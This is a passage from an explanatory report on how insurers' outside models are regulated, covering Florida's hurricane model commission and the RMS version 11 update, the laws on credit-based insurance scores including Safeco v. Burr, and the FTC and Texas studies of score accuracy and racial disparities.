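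Before the visit, the team asked which updates to the historical storm database had mattered, and why the new hazard component changed loss costs by up to 30 percent across several counties. On site, it reviewed the effects of new simulated storms, ZIP Code locations, terrain and storm asymmetry. It also reviewed comparisons of modeled losses with past claims, and saw no sign that the vendor had adjusted one component to make up for another. The vendor had to correct a minor deficiency, empty cells in a table of how often hurricanes occur.

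A similar visit in May covered the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, which university researchers run with state money. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on it lists four deficiencies, each a missing explanation or definition. The researchers also corrected a flowchart whose labels did not fit the hurricane model.

The team also asked why the public model treats all manufactured homes as single-wide. The researchers answered that insurers' data rarely include the size, and that a home twice as large and twice as valuable suffers about the same percentage of damage. The model used repair prices from 2008, and the researchers had not used any damage observations from after 2004 to validate its predictions for interiors and utilities. The team discussed the reasons for using old data and marked the standard as met. The report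 does not give those reasons under that standard, so an outside reader cannot judge them there.

Both models passed. The reviews produced more documentation and made the developers defend their assumptions before specialists, which few insurers acting alone could have made them do.

### What acceptance settles in a rate case

Florida law (*Fla. Stat. 627.0628*) requires an insurer to calculate hurricane losses for a rate filing using methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable. The insurer "may not modify or adjust" them, and it can keep using one for 120 days after the model's acceptance expires.

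The insurer still has to apply the model properly. The law's statement of intent allows a challenge if a preponderance of the evidence shows that the insurer applied it erroneously. The commission also accepts only a named version of a model with particular settings, which can change the result. In RMS's model, for example, users could choose whether to include the part of flood damage that wind insurers sometimes end up paying.

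The insurer also answers for its data. RMS told the Louisiana officials that each insurer had to find out its customers' roof types. If the insurer left the roof type blank, the model used the mix typical of the parish. Two insurers could run the same accepted model on the same street and get different loss estimates because one had better records.

Florida's Office of Insurance Regulation makes the final decision on the price. Using an accepted model does not show that the insurer's expenses, profit or estimates for other risks are reasonable, or that the whole rate meets the legal test.

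Florida gives insurers less freedom with hurricane models than they had with ISO's loss costs, which they could adjust. An insurer's main choice is which accepted model to use, and six developers had models that passed under the 2023 standards. The statute expressly permits averaging several models' results for flood insurance but has no such provision for hurricanes.

### The secrecy exemption

Florida normally requires public bodies to meet in public and release their records. Vendors refused to reveal trade secrets under these rules because competitors could attend the meetings or read the transcripts. At first, the commission relied on the professional team to see the secret material at the vendors' offices.

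In 2005 the legislature exempted trade secrets in hurricane models from both requirements, so that commission members could examine them too. A 2010 law required the commission to record its closed sessions, but the recordings are also secret. The exemption was due to expire, but the legislature made it permanent in 2019 (Florida Senate, *HB 7091 — OGSR/Hurricane and Flood Loss Model Trade Secrets*).

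Phones and laptops stay out of reach during the closed session, except for equipment the meeting needs. The vendor hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves. Members cannot vote in the session, and if they discuss anything there that is not secret, they must discuss it again in public.

The argument for secrecy is that it lets the state inspect the models much more closely. According to the commission's manual, vendors were willing to reveal all their trade secrets if the information stayed confidential and under their control. The consumer advocate, who sits on the commission, can also see these secrets. Florida's legislature made much the same argument for keeping credit-scoring formulas confidential.

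The argument against the exemption is that the people who pay the premiums cannot check the evidence. A homeowner can read that a model met the standard for damage functions, but the data behind that finding may have appeared only in the closed session. Independent engineers cannot test the secret parts either. Most insurers are also excluded, since only those with someone on the commission are represented in the closed session. The exemption therefore lets the state inspect the model but does little to help the deployer understand it.

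### Errors and updates after acceptance

A vendor that finds a difference between the accepted model and the one its customers use must tell the commission without delay. The next step depends on how much the difference changes the results.

| Effect on Florida results | What happens |
|---|---|
| No change in any ZIP Code's loss cost or in any probable maximum loss | The vendor files an explanation and the model remains accepted |
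| Changes of no more than 1 percent in any ZIP Code's loss cost, or changes in probable maximum loss too small to affect the third significant digit | The vendor has 14 days to correct the model, and the commission votes on the new version |
| Anything larger | The commission suspends acceptance immediately, and withdraws it if the vendor does not correct the model within 60 days |

Planned updates have a separate procedure. If the vendor's experts certify that an update leaves Florida's results unchanged, the commission's chair can approve it after consulting at least three members of the professional team. New ZIP Code data is allowed to change the results slightly if the changes make geographic sense. Most other changes to Florida losses have to wait for the next full review.

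These rules tie acceptance to a specific version of a model, so an insurer has some assurance that it is running the version the state inspected. The rules depend heavily on the vendor's honesty and record-keeping, because insurers have no copy of the code to compare.

### RMS version 11

In February 2011, RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model, the first revision since 2003 to update all four components. According to Canadian Underwriter (2011), RMS had analyzed more than $18 billion of claims and used ten times as much wind data as before. The main change in Louisiana was a new calculation of how storms weaken after landfall, which raised the expected damage inland.

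The results changed sharply. Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) gives increases in insurers' estimated losses of 20 to 100 percent, and more for some concentrated portfolios. In Louisiana, RMS's estimate of average annual losses rose from $710 million to $1,066 million, or 50 percent. The local figures varied even more:

- In inland Caddo Parish, the hurricane part of RMS's illustrative rate rose from almost nothing to 0.07, an increase of 8,402 percent. Because other costs made up nearly all of the rate, the total rose by only 4 percent.
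- In coastal Cameron Parish, the hurricane part fell by 9 percent, from 4.28 to 3.88.
- In St. Bernard Parish, it rose by 35 percent, from 1.36 to 1.84.

Florida's statewide expected losses rose just 6.5 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Approves RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). But risk had moved from parts of the coast to the interior, where some insurers had concentrated their business because they thought it safer. RMS said most companies' estimates rose 50 to 70 percent, and some well over 100 percent. At least six insurers stopped taking new customers in the state.

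Insurers had good reason to hesitate. Michael Kerner of the insurer Zurich said, "Nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed." The buildings Zurich insured were much the same as the day before, but he said the company could not ignore the model because rating agencies might use it to judge Zurich. Standard & Poor's had already put on watch for a possible downgrade 17 catastrophe bonds, which lose investors money if a disaster is severe enough.

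Florida's commission accepted version 11 of RMS's hurricane model in early June, which allowed insurers to use it in rate filings. Hemenway (2011) reported in *New RMS Hurricane Model Approved in Florida* that Martin Simons, an actuary who reviewed the model for the state, called it "adequately justified" and said the reviewers had "truly grilled" RMS.

The model had begun to affect prices long before that. Guy Carpenter's *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011) describes several reinsurers adjusting their prices for version 11 in January, before any insurer or broker had a copy. Reinsurers did not need the commission's approval. In PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011), an executive at Munich Reinsurance America said that rates for large US property renewals rose by more than 10 percent in June and July, and attributed much of the increase to the new model.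 Florida lawmakers had let insurers file separately to recover reinsurance costs, up to 15 percent per policyholder a year. So a model could raise a homeowner's premium through the price of reinsurance, even if the insurer had not used it in its own filing.

The episode also showed that a model's acceptance by the commission did not mean later versions would agree with it. RMS's earlier models had passed under every set of Florida standards since 1997, yet the new version gave a very different picture of inland risk. A Louisiana official told RMS that it had been off by 50 percent the year before. RMS would not say it had been wrong, only that new data and science had changed its view. The commission's terms "accurate" and "reliable" do not mean that a model's predicted losses are close to the truth. An accurate model meets the current standards for scientifically acceptable projections,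 and a reliable one gives statistically similar results on repeated use without known bias.

RMS later promised tools to "open the black box" and let customers examine the model's results more easily.

### A public model and California's wildfire review

Florida's public model gives the state an alternative to private vendors. It first passed the commission's review under the 2006 standards and has to meet the same requirements as commercial models. The hurricane secrecy exemption covers only trade secrets from private companies, so it does not protect the universities. But the repair prices from 2008 suggest that public ownership does not guarantee a better model. The team that met the reviewers in 2025 had 14 people, including three doctoral students, and would struggle to match the research budget of a firm like RMS.

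In California, the Department of Insurance both reviews wildfire models and decides on insurers' rates, whereas Florida separates the two jobs. California's rules had long required home insurers to estimate catastrophe losses from at least 20 years of past experience. New regulations at the end of 2024 allowed them to use wildfire models that the department had reviewed, and in July 2025 Verisk's became the first to complete the process. Having one department do both jobs should make it easier to see how a model's weaknesses affect a particular filing. But the department needs its own specialists or has to hire them, and the same officials have to judge the science while under pressure over prices and the availability of insurance.

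Central inspection is probably much cheaper than having every insurer hire meteorologists and engineers to examine the same code. Florida's commissioners are unpaid, and the state's hurricane reinsurance fund covers their travel and staff. Vendors do considerable work to prepare for each review. Delay is a bigger drawback than expense. The commission adopted its current standards in October 2025 and will first vote on models under them between May and July 2027. The model that Impact Forecasting submitted in November 2024 used storm data only through 2022. This pace suits hurricane models better than it would suit a product updated every few months, because one hurricane season rarely changes the long-run estimate.

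The more serious risk is that insurers rely on the commission's approval instead of their own judgment. Some insurers questioned version 11 in 2011, and XL ran its portfolio through RMS's model and others before concluding that the change made no difference to it. Florida's hurricane reinsurance fund protected itself by combining several models and giving outliers little weight. A small insurer preparing a rate filing has less reason to do such work, because it cannot adjust an accepted model even if it finds a fault. If the model underestimates claims, the insurer still has to pay them, while the statute protects the commission's members from liability for their decisions.

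## Credit-based insurance scores and how the law divided the duties, 1990s to 2007

Credit-based scores reached American insurers at about the same time as hurricane models, but the states handled them differently. They relied mainly on a federal law about credit records and a model act that a group of state legislators adopted in 2002, rather than having a panel of experts question the vendor. These laws made the credit bureau responsible for the records and the insurer responsible for almost everything else, which left few duties for the firm that wrote the formula.

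### How a score is built and delivered

Insurers had long looked at bankruptcies when someone applied for home insurance. In the early 1990s Fair Isaac, which already sold credit scores to lenders, led research into using much more of the credit record. According to the FTC, Fair Isaac released the first modern insurance score, for home insurance, in 1993 and a car insurance score in 1995. ChoicePoint introduced a rival car insurance score at about the same time.

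The home score predicted how likely a customer was to file a claim. The car scores predicted the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums received. If one group of drivers averages $600 in claims and $1,000 in premiums, and another averages $900 in claims and $1,500 in premiums, both have a loss ratio of 0.6 because the prices already reflect the difference in risk. A score built on loss ratios therefore identifies risks that the insurer's prices don't already reflect.

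The Alaska Division of Insurance's *Insurance Score Models* sorts the information in these formulas into six groups: public records (including debts sent to collection agencies), payment history, length of credit history, applications for new credit, types of credit and outstanding debt. Each model uses only some of this information, and models can weigh the same fact differently. For example, one model might treat a loan or card balance as high at 50 percent of the limit, and another at 75 percent.

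An invented model shows the steps. Every driver starts with 700 points, and the formula makes these changes:

- plus 30 for a credit history longer than ten years;
- plus 30 if the driver made every payment on time in the past two years;
- minus 15 for each credit card close to its limit;
- minus 40 for a debt in collection, and another 20 if it is less than a year old.

A driver with a 12-year history, one late payment and one card near its limit scores 715. A new debt in collection would reduce that to 655. The insurer receives the number along with reason codes, which stand for the facts that hurt the score most. In this case they would be the debt, the late payment, the debt's recent date and the card. The insurer then uses its own table to turn the score into a price:

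| Score | Multiplier | Annual premium |
|---|---|---|
| 750 or more | 0.85 | $850 |
| 700 to 749 | 0.95 | $950 |
| 660 to 699, or no credit information | 1.00 | $1,000 |
| Below 660 | 1.15 | $1,150 |

The debt costs this driver $200 a year. A flaw in either the formula or the table could cause an overcharge, but an insurer that buys its scores may be able to inspect only the table.

Competition helped credit-based insurance scores spread. In the early 1990s Progressive predicted risk well enough to find safe drivers whom other insurers were overcharging, and it won some of them with lower prices. Its rivals responded by improving their own predictions. By 2005 the 15 largest car insurers, which had 72 percent of the market, all used the scores.

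Some large insurers built their own scoring models. A Fair Isaac representative counted only six such companies in 2006, but by industry estimates, insurers' own scores had about half the market among companies that used scoring. Fair Isaac sold its scores to roughly 350 firms. Smaller insurers mostly lacked the claims data and specialists to build a model, so they would also have had trouble checking one.

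### What insurers and regulators could see

In a 2003 column for Insurance Journal, Richard Rambeck wrote that insurers at first told regulators and the public that the scores worked but that the method was proprietary. He wrote that this approach succeeded for a few years, until almost every insurer had a scoring system. Some of these systems were crude. One insurer's "credit score" was the name of the customer's mortgage provider.

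Complaints from insurance agents, more than those from customers, got legislators' attention. In 2002, lawmakers in 28 states introduced bills to restrict scoring, and five states enacted laws. The next year, more than 40 legislatures took up the subject.

An insurer that bought its scores could know almost as little about them as the regulator did, as GEICO's contract showed. The public knew even less. Alaska's regulator published its list of credit characteristics because most insurers and vendors would not let the public inspect their models. Readers could learn from the list that a large debt in collection counted more than a small one, but not how many points either would take off a score.

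### The division of duties in federal law

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, long before anyone sold an insurance score. The act places duties on "consumer reporting agencies", such as credit bureaus, and on the companies that use their reports.

The consumer reporting agency is responsible for the consumer's credit record. *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a report by FTC staff, lists the reporting agency's main duties, which are to have reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, leave outdated negative information out of most reports, show consumers their files, and follow a set process when someone disputes an item.

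The insurer answers for telling the customer. If it takes adverse action based even partly on a credit report, the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 1681m* (2022) requires a notice that:

- tells the customer about the action;
- names the reporting agency and gives its address and telephone number;
- states that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it;
- explains the customer's right to a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute any errors.

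The notice thus sends the customer to a company that can correct the record but cannot explain the price. The statute now also requires the user to disclose any "numerical credit score" it relied on, with related information. But the statutory definition, quoted by the Supreme Court in *Safeco v. Burr*, covers scores that lenders use to predict credit behavior such as default. A score that predicts insurance claims appears to fall outside that definition, and the FTC's guidance to insurers does not list the score among the notice's required contents. Insurance customers therefore had to rely mainly on state law to learn the reasons for an insurer's decision.

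Neither set of duties covers the formula. A customer can dispute an item in the file, but not a badly chosen weight in the formula. The firm that wrote the formula may not count as a reporting agency. In the FTC staff's view, a company that only sells software for processing credit reports is not a reporting agency, because it does not assemble or evaluate information. A company that runs such software and sends consumer information to others may be one. A vendor's duties could therefore depend on whether it ran the formula itself or left that to a bureau or insurer.

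### Safeco v. Burr

Edo's case against GEICO reached the Supreme Court together with one against Safeco. Safeco used credit reports to set first premiums for Charles Burr and Shannon Massey, and offered both of them rates above its best. It sent them no notices because it thought a first premium could not be an "increase" when the customer had paid nothing before. The trial court agreed. The court of appeals ruled against both insurers, holding that an insurer had to send a notice whenever a better credit report would have lowered the price.

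The Supreme Court's 2007 opinion, on FindLaw, set a narrower test for a first premium:

1. A first premium can be an increase. The government gave the example of a gas station owner who charges a driver he dislikes more than the posted price. He has increased the price even if the driver has never stopped there before.
2. The credit report must have made the difference. If the insurer would have charged the same without it, no notice is due.
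3. The comparison is with the neutral price, as GEICO had argued, not with the price for someone with the best possible score.

In the invented example, the driver who scores 655 pays $1,150 instead of the neutral $1,000, so the insurer must send a notice. The driver who scores 715 pays $950 and gets no notice, although the best price is $850. At renewal, the comparison is with the previous price. If the 715 driver brings two more cards close to their limits, the score falls to 685 and the premium rises to $1,000. The insurer then owes a notice, even though $1,000 is the neutral price.

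Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, objected that federal law let insurers choose their own neutral score. People without a credit history are often poor credit risks, so an insurer might set the neutral score quite low, and only customers who scored lower would hear that their credit had cost them money. In the example, an insurer that assigned a neutral customer the 1.15 multiplier would never owe a new customer a notice. GEICO once sent notices to everyone it did not offer a "preferred" policy, but stopped after it devised the neutral comparison.

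Customers who could not prove a loss could collect damages only for a willful violation. The Court held that this included reckless disregard of the law, meaning that a company took an unjustifiably high risk of breaking it and the risk was either known or so obvious that the company should have known. Safeco's reading was wrong, but it had some basis in the statute's wording, and a trial judge had accepted it. No appeals court ruling or authoritative FTC guidance contradicted it at the time. FTC staff had taken the customers' side on what counted as adverse action in a letter, but they described the letter as informal and not binding. Because Safeco's reading was reasonable, it did not matter whether the company had acted in bad faith.

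An insurer that repeated Safeco's mistake after 2007 would have had a much weaker defense, but customers may no longer be able to sue over it. In 2003, after Edo had filed suit, Congress added a paragraph that bars private claims for "any failure by any person to comply with this section" and leaves enforcement to federal agencies and officials. Because the paragraph appears among rules on notices to borrowers, a customer could argue that it covers only those notices, but its wording covers the whole section. The FTC can seek up to $4,983 per violation.

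### The legislators' model act

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, wrote a model act to cover much of what federal law left out. A model act has no force until a state enacts it. NCOIL adopted its act in November 2002 and has renewed it several times, most recently on November 15, 2025.

NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2002) bars insurers from using a score calculated from income, gender, address, ethnic group, religion, marital status or nationality. An insurer may not count debts in collection against a customer if the credit report labels them as medical. It also may not refuse, cancel or decline to renew a policy solely because of credit information, and it must generally update that information at least every 36 months. These rules apply to the insurer even when another firm wrote the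 formula, so an insurer that has not seen it has to trust the vendor's assurance that the formula complies.

The rules on explanations are easier to meet. After an adverse action, the insurer must describe up to four main factors clearly and specifically enough to show the basis for its decision. A phrase such as "poor credit history" is not enough, but standardized explanations from credit bureaus and other vendors are sufficient under the act. An insurer that cannot see the formula could hardly write a better explanation itself, and the rule gives it little reason to ask the vendor for one.

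Insurers must file their scoring models with the state, and a third party may file for them. The vendor can therefore give the formula to the regulator without showing it to the insurer, which avoids the difficulty insurers had in Florida. ISO had also filed for insurers, but it held licenses and submitted to examinations. The model act does not give the regulator power to license or examine a score vendor. The filing "may include" claims data that justify the use of credit, but does not have to, and the whole filing is a trade secret.

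The act also requires insurers to cover an insurance agent's liability and legal costs if someone sues the agent over a score, as long as the agent followed the insurer's instructions and the law. It does not require vendors to indemnify insurers in the same way, so an insurer that loses money because of a faulty formula has to rely on its contract with the vendor or on general law.

The *Review of NCOIL Insurance Scoring Model* (2009), by the consumer group Center for Economic Justice, attributes the agents' protection from liability to a bargain in which insurers' trade associations offered it and one or two large agents' groups endorsed credit scoring in return. The responsible NCOIL committee approved the act by 20 to 5, and the group counted at least seven voting members who worked in insurance. This is an opponent's account, but it would explain why a law about customers' credit information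 indemnified agents.

### How the states departed from the model

Of the 19 states that passed laws on insurance scores in 2003, 13 followed the model act, according to Insurance Journal's *Most States Opt for Limited Regulation of Insurance Scoring* (2003). Four passed weaker laws, and Virginia and Alaska went slightly further. State rules still vary widely. The examples below come from the NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), except New York's rule on revisions, which is in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Insurance Law*.

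| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| New York | Insurers must file the model at least 45 days before use and a summary of any revision within 45 days |
| Connecticut | The filing must show the proposed correlation between credit information and losses |
| Rhode Island | Insurers must demonstrate that the score predicts losses |
| Idaho | The premium at the highest credit factor may be no more than twice the premium at the lowest |
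| South Carolina | Car insurers must keep a credit report used for pricing for three years and make it available to the applicant |
| Maryland | Insurers may not use credit history for home insurance, and may use it to price only new car policies |
| Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan | Insurers may not use credit scores to set car insurance rates |

New York's rule covers revisions, which the model act does not mention. But the regulator gets only a summary, which may arrive after the insurer has started using the new version. New York also bars anyone from obtaining the filing for a lawsuit or using it as evidence, so a customer who sues cannot rely on the document most likely to explain the price.

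In South Carolina, GEICO would probably have needed a different contract, because it never received the credit reports behind its scores. Idaho's cap limits the damage a bad formula can do, even if no one understands the formula. The invented price table would easily meet that cap, because $1,150 is about 1.35 times $850.

Banning credit scores ends the question of who answers for the formula, but it also shifts costs among customers. Insurance Journal reported in 2003 that premiums had risen significantly for many Maryland customers with good scores since the state banned the use of scores in home insurance. Regulators cannot always impose a ban. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2010 that the state's insurance regulator lacked the authority to ban credit scores in pricing, and the state's current rule for car insurance is in a statute.

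### The argument over secret filings

The Center for Economic Justice wanted the filed models to be public, like the rest of an insurer's rate filing. It argued that no regulator would let ISO hide its loss costs and how it calculated them. It also said insurers already knew which credit facts mattered, so secrecy kept only customers uninformed.

The group thought the standard reason codes were of little use to customers. A driver can understand that two at-fault accidents raised the premium, but cannot tell from "too many retail accounts" how many is too many. The group proposed giving customers the value the insurer had used for each factor and the value that would have scored best. It reported that by 2009 the credit bureau TransUnion had adopted something close to this in its reason codes and had dropped its claim that its models were trade secrets.

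Insurers argued that disclosing their models would hurt them competitively. The consumer group pointed out that they kept using scores in states with public filings. This is weak evidence against the insurers' argument, because they said most of them used different models in those states. The decisions by ChoicePoint and later TransUnion to disclose models they were selling are stronger evidence. But an insurer that has built a model to beat its competitors may have more to lose from publication than a firm that sells the same score to everyone.

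The secrecy would matter less if regulators examined the models thoroughly. The Center for Economic Justice said that they rarely did, and that in most states no regulator had ever challenged or rejected a model. In September 2009, two NAIC committees considered whether to regulate score vendors as advisory organizations, the category that covered ISO. *NAIC Says It Needs More Data As Credit Score Inquiry Continues* (Gusman, 2009) quotes the Illinois insurance director, Michael McRaith, who wanted the power to review the vendors "from top to bottom", including how they developed their models.

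Vendors and insurers answered that regulators already had access to the models and that the vendors did not fit the legal definition. Birny Birnbaum, who led the Center for Economic Justice, thought the vendors did fit it but called the debate a distraction. He wanted regulators to collect their own data on how insurers used credit information so they could check the industry's claims.

A regulator with the formula can reproduce a score, but it needs the vendor's records to learn how the vendor chose its data and weights, and claims data to judge whether the resulting prices are justified. The committees left the meeting with more questions for the industry, and the wider dispute over scoring continues. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators challenged six insurers over the practice (Finkelstein, 2026, *Insurers under fire for using credit scores to set rates*).

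### One wrong debt

Suppose that a credit bureau puts a stranger's unpaid phone bill in the file of the driver who should score 715. The score falls to 655, and she pays $1,150 for a one-year policy instead of $950. In a state that has adopted the model act, her complaint would go through these steps:

1. The insurer sends the federal notice, because $1,150 is above the neutral price. It also gives up to four reasons, probably in the vendor's standard wording. One of them is a debt in collection.
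2. She requests a free copy of her credit report, finds the phone bill and disputes it with the bureau. The bureau has to investigate and correct the record. The insurer cannot do this for her.
3. The bureau or the driver tells the insurer about the correction. The insurer has 30 days to recalculate her premium using the correct information.
4. The insurer refunds what she overpaid, going back 12 months or for the length of the policy, whichever is shorter.

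If she discovers the error after 27 months, she has overpaid by $450 but gets back at most $200. With six-month policies, the limit could be $100. She could sue the bureau for the rest, but the mistake alone would not be enough; she would have to show that the bureau had broken a duty, such as having reasonable procedures for accuracy. The refund rule also protects only current customers. If she had rejected the $1,150 quote and bought a more expensive policy elsewhere, the first insurer would owe her nothing.

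The insurer would answer to the state regulator if it failed to explain, recalculate or refund. The bureau would answer under the federal act for how it handled the dispute. The vendor would have no part in the complaint, because its formula worked as intended.

Another driver might never learn of the same error unless she checks her credit report. If her correct score is 760, the phone bill reduces it to 700 and raises her annual premium from $850 to $950. Because $950 is still below the neutral price, the insurer owes her no federal notice under *Safeco* when she first buys the policy.

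The dispute process does not work when the error is in the formula rather than the credit report. Suppose the vendor's software counts a debt that the report correctly labels as medical. The bureau has nothing to correct, so the customer cannot use the process to get a new premium and a refund. The insurer has broken the model act's ban on counting such debts, and the regulator can act against the insurer, but the insurer may not be able to find the fault without the vendor's help.

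## What outside testing showed about credit-based scores

Outsiders who cannot see a scoring formula can still collect the scores it produces and compare them with later claims. American researchers did this several times in the 2000s. Congress ordered the most thorough study through the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003, which required the Federal Trade Commission to find out whether insurance scores predicted losses, how they affected minority and low-income customers, and whether another model could predict as well with less effect on those groups. The agency published its results for car insurance in July 2007.

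### How to test a score without the formula

The FTC sorted drivers into ten equal groups by their scores at the start of the study year and compared the average amount insurers then paid out for each group.

Low-scoring drivers may also be younger or have worse driving records, which insurers already charge for. The agency therefore controlled for these factors with a model that multiplies them together:

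predicted claims cost = base cost × age factor × driving record factor × … × score factor

A score factor of 1.7 for the lowest group means that its drivers cost an estimated 1.7 times as much as drivers in the highest group who match them on the model's other variables.

The score might still predict claims only because it stands in for something else, such as race. Suppose drivers in group A cost insurers $100 a year in claims and drivers in group B cost $150, whatever their scores. If group B makes up 80 percent of low scorers and 20 percent of high scorers, low scorers cost $140 on average and high scorers $110. The score seems to predict claims, although it predicts nothing within either group.

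Statisticians call such a variable a proxy. Once the model includes group membership, the factor for a pure proxy falls to 1. If the score also has predictive value beyond group membership, the factor falls only part of the way to 1, and the size of the drop measures the proxy effect.

### Where the FTC's data came from

Five insurers, with 27 percent of the car insurance market in 2000, gave the FTC policy records they had originally supplied to EPIC, an actuarial firm that insurance trade associations had hired for their own study. Some insurers in that study did not agree to share their data with the agency. The records covered 1.4 million policies in force at some time between July 2000 and June 2001, and most of the analysis used a sample of 275,509. ChoicePoint calculated the scores from June 2000 credit records.

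The agency had to get information on race elsewhere. The credit bureau Experian looked up the Social Security number or date of birth of the customer on each of 400,000 policies, and the Social Security Administration found 308,746 of these people in its files. Before 1981, the Social Security application form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other", and more than half of the people with usable answers had filled in only that version.

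To fill the gap, the agency studied 91,519 people who had answered both the old and the new form. It used their answers, surnames, gender, countries of birth and the racial makeup of their census blocks to estimate how the others would have answered. Someone with an 85 percent chance of being white, 10 percent of being Asian and 5 percent of being Hispanic entered the analysis as three records, weighted by those probabilities. For income, the agency had only the median for each driver's neighborhood.

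### How well the scores predicted claims

The FTC found that, with other rating factors held constant, drivers in the lowest tenth of scores cost insurers 1.7 times as much as those in the highest tenth for damage to other people's property, and 2.2 times as much for injuries to other people. The difference arose mainly because low scorers filed more claims. The average claim was about the same size at every score, except in comprehensive coverage, which includes theft.

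The agency got similar results with a Fair Isaac score, so the test did not depend on ChoicePoint's decision to publish its models. It also checked the insurers' figures against a claims database that ChoicePoint ran for the industry, and people with low scores had higher claim costs there too. But in the six months after the study year, the relationship between scores and costs became much flatter for collision coverage and somewhat flatter for property damage. The agency thought scores might lose some of their predictive power as they age.

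Nobody could establish why the scores worked. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully, or low scorers may drive more miles. Low scorers may also spend less on maintenance, in which case scores should matter less for new cars. Among the oldest cars, drivers in the lowest tenth of scores cost insurers 1.81 times as much as those in the highest tenth. Among the newest cars, the ratio was still 1.68, so maintenance could explain only a small part of the relationship.

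### Which drivers the scores burdened

The FTC predicted each driver's claims with and without the score. Adding it lowered the prediction for 59 percent of drivers and raised it for 41 percent. The median decrease was 13 percent and the median increase 16 percent. The effects differed by group:

| Group | Median driver's position among all scores | Share whose predicted cost rose | Average change in predicted cost |
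|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 23rd percentile | 64% | +10.0% |
| Hispanics | 32nd percentile | 53% | +4.2% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | 54th percentile | 38% | −1.6% |
| Asians | 52nd percentile | 34% | −4.9% |

These figures are changes in predicted claims rather than premiums, because insurers had probably set most of the premiums in the data without using scores. The agency assumed that competition would eventually bring prices into line with predicted claims. It thought its figures probably overstated the effect on prices so far, since insurers did not always apply scores to existing customers.

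Age, gender and neighborhood income explained little of the gap in scores. Controlling for all three moved the median African American driver only from the 23rd to the 27th percentile.

### How much of the effect was proxy

Scores generally predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, so they could not be purely a proxy for race or ethnicity. They could still be a partial proxy, because claims also differed between groups. With other rating factors held constant but scores left out, insurers paid 48 percent more for African American drivers than for white drivers under injury liability coverage. For property damage, the difference was 1 percent.

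The FTC then added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model that included scores. The figures below are the claims cost of the lowest tenth of scores relative to that of the highest tenth.

| Coverage | Without race, ethnicity and income | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to others' property | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Injuries to others | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

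Three of the four factors fell, but all stayed well above 1. The largest drop was in comprehensive coverage. The agency advised caution about that drop because its measure of local risk came from accident claims and was a poor guide to theft.

With these controls, scores raised the predicted cost of African American drivers by 8.9 percent instead of 10 percent, and that of Hispanic drivers by 3.5 percent instead of 4.2 percent. The proxy effect therefore accounted for about a ninth of the original increase for African American drivers and a sixth for Hispanic drivers. Some ordinary rating factors, such as local accident risk, had proportionally similar proxy effects.

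Most of the burden on African American and Hispanic drivers remained after the agency removed the proxy effect. These results would reassure someone who objects only to hidden use of race much more than someone who objects to any large difference between racial groups. The test could not show why credit histories differed so much between groups. It also could not rule out that scores partly stood in for a driver's own income, because the agency had income data only for neighborhoods.

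### The attempt to build a fairer score

Congress also wanted to know whether a model could predict claims equally well with smaller differences between groups. The FTC started with 180 facts that ChoicePoint had drawn from each credit report and built a baseline score from the 15 that together best predicted claims. Six of them concerned late payments and similar problems. One was whether the report contained certain delinquencies or adverse public records, which was true of 44 percent of African Americans and 15.5 percent of whites.

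The agency then tried three alternatives:

- It controlled for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income while choosing the facts and their weights. Thirteen of the 15 facts stayed the same.
- It built a score using data on white drivers only. Eight facts changed, but they were of the same general kinds.
- It penalized facts that differed greatly between white and minority drivers. No late-payment facts remained in the score.

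The first two scores predicted claims about as well as the baseline but left large gaps between groups. The third reduced the share of African Americans in the lowest tenth from 27 to 14 percent but predicted claims much less well.

The agency concluded that no suitable alternative was readily available, though one might still exist. It had searched only among facts from credit reports, so a combination of credit and other information might work better. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for smaller differences.

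### Texas and other studies

Texas lawmakers had ordered their own study in 2003. It covered 2 million policyholders and six insurers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Texas Study Finds Credit Score, Claims Link* (2005). The regulator used each insurer's own scoring model, took race from state public safety records and identified Hispanic customers by surname. The FTC quotes the study's finding that average scores were roughly 10 to 35 percent worse for Black customers than for white customers, and 5 to 25 percent worse for Hispanic customers. Customers from richer areas had better scores at some insurers but not at others, and it was unclear whether the formulas or the mix of customers caused this difference.

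A second report, which insurance commissioner Jose Montemayor (2005) sent to the legislature that January, controlled for other rating factors. It used almost 2 million vehicle-years of liability coverage from four car insurers and more than 600,000 house-years from two home insurers. The tenth of policyholders with the worst scores typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claims experience of the tenth with the best scores.

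The home insurance results were less stable. When the department counted every type of claim, credit was the fourth most important predictor of how often customers filed claims. It ranked first when the department left out water damage and weather claims, because mold claims and storms had distorted the data.

Montemayor had suspected that scores were a surrogate for a factor the law did not allow, and proof of that would have given the commissioner legal grounds to ban them. After the study, Montemayor concluded that scores added real information about risk and that the law did not allow a ban merely because some groups fared worse. But the second report's models did not include race. They showed that credit added information beyond factors such as driving record and territory, but not how much of that information came from credit acting as a proxy for race. The FTC tested this directly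 two years later.

Other studies had weaker data on race or none. In 2004, Missouri's regulator compared average scores from 12 insurers with the makeup of ZIP codes. Scores were lower where more minority or low-income people lived, even after the regulator controlled for education, marital status and housing values. But a ZIP code average cannot show which residents have the low scores. In 2003, University of Texas researchers used data from five car insurers and found that customers with low scores had more and larger claims.

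In the studies that used claims data, customers with low scores filed more claims. Texas and the FTC both found that African American and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average. The evidence on claim size and income was mixed.

### The dispute over who chose the data

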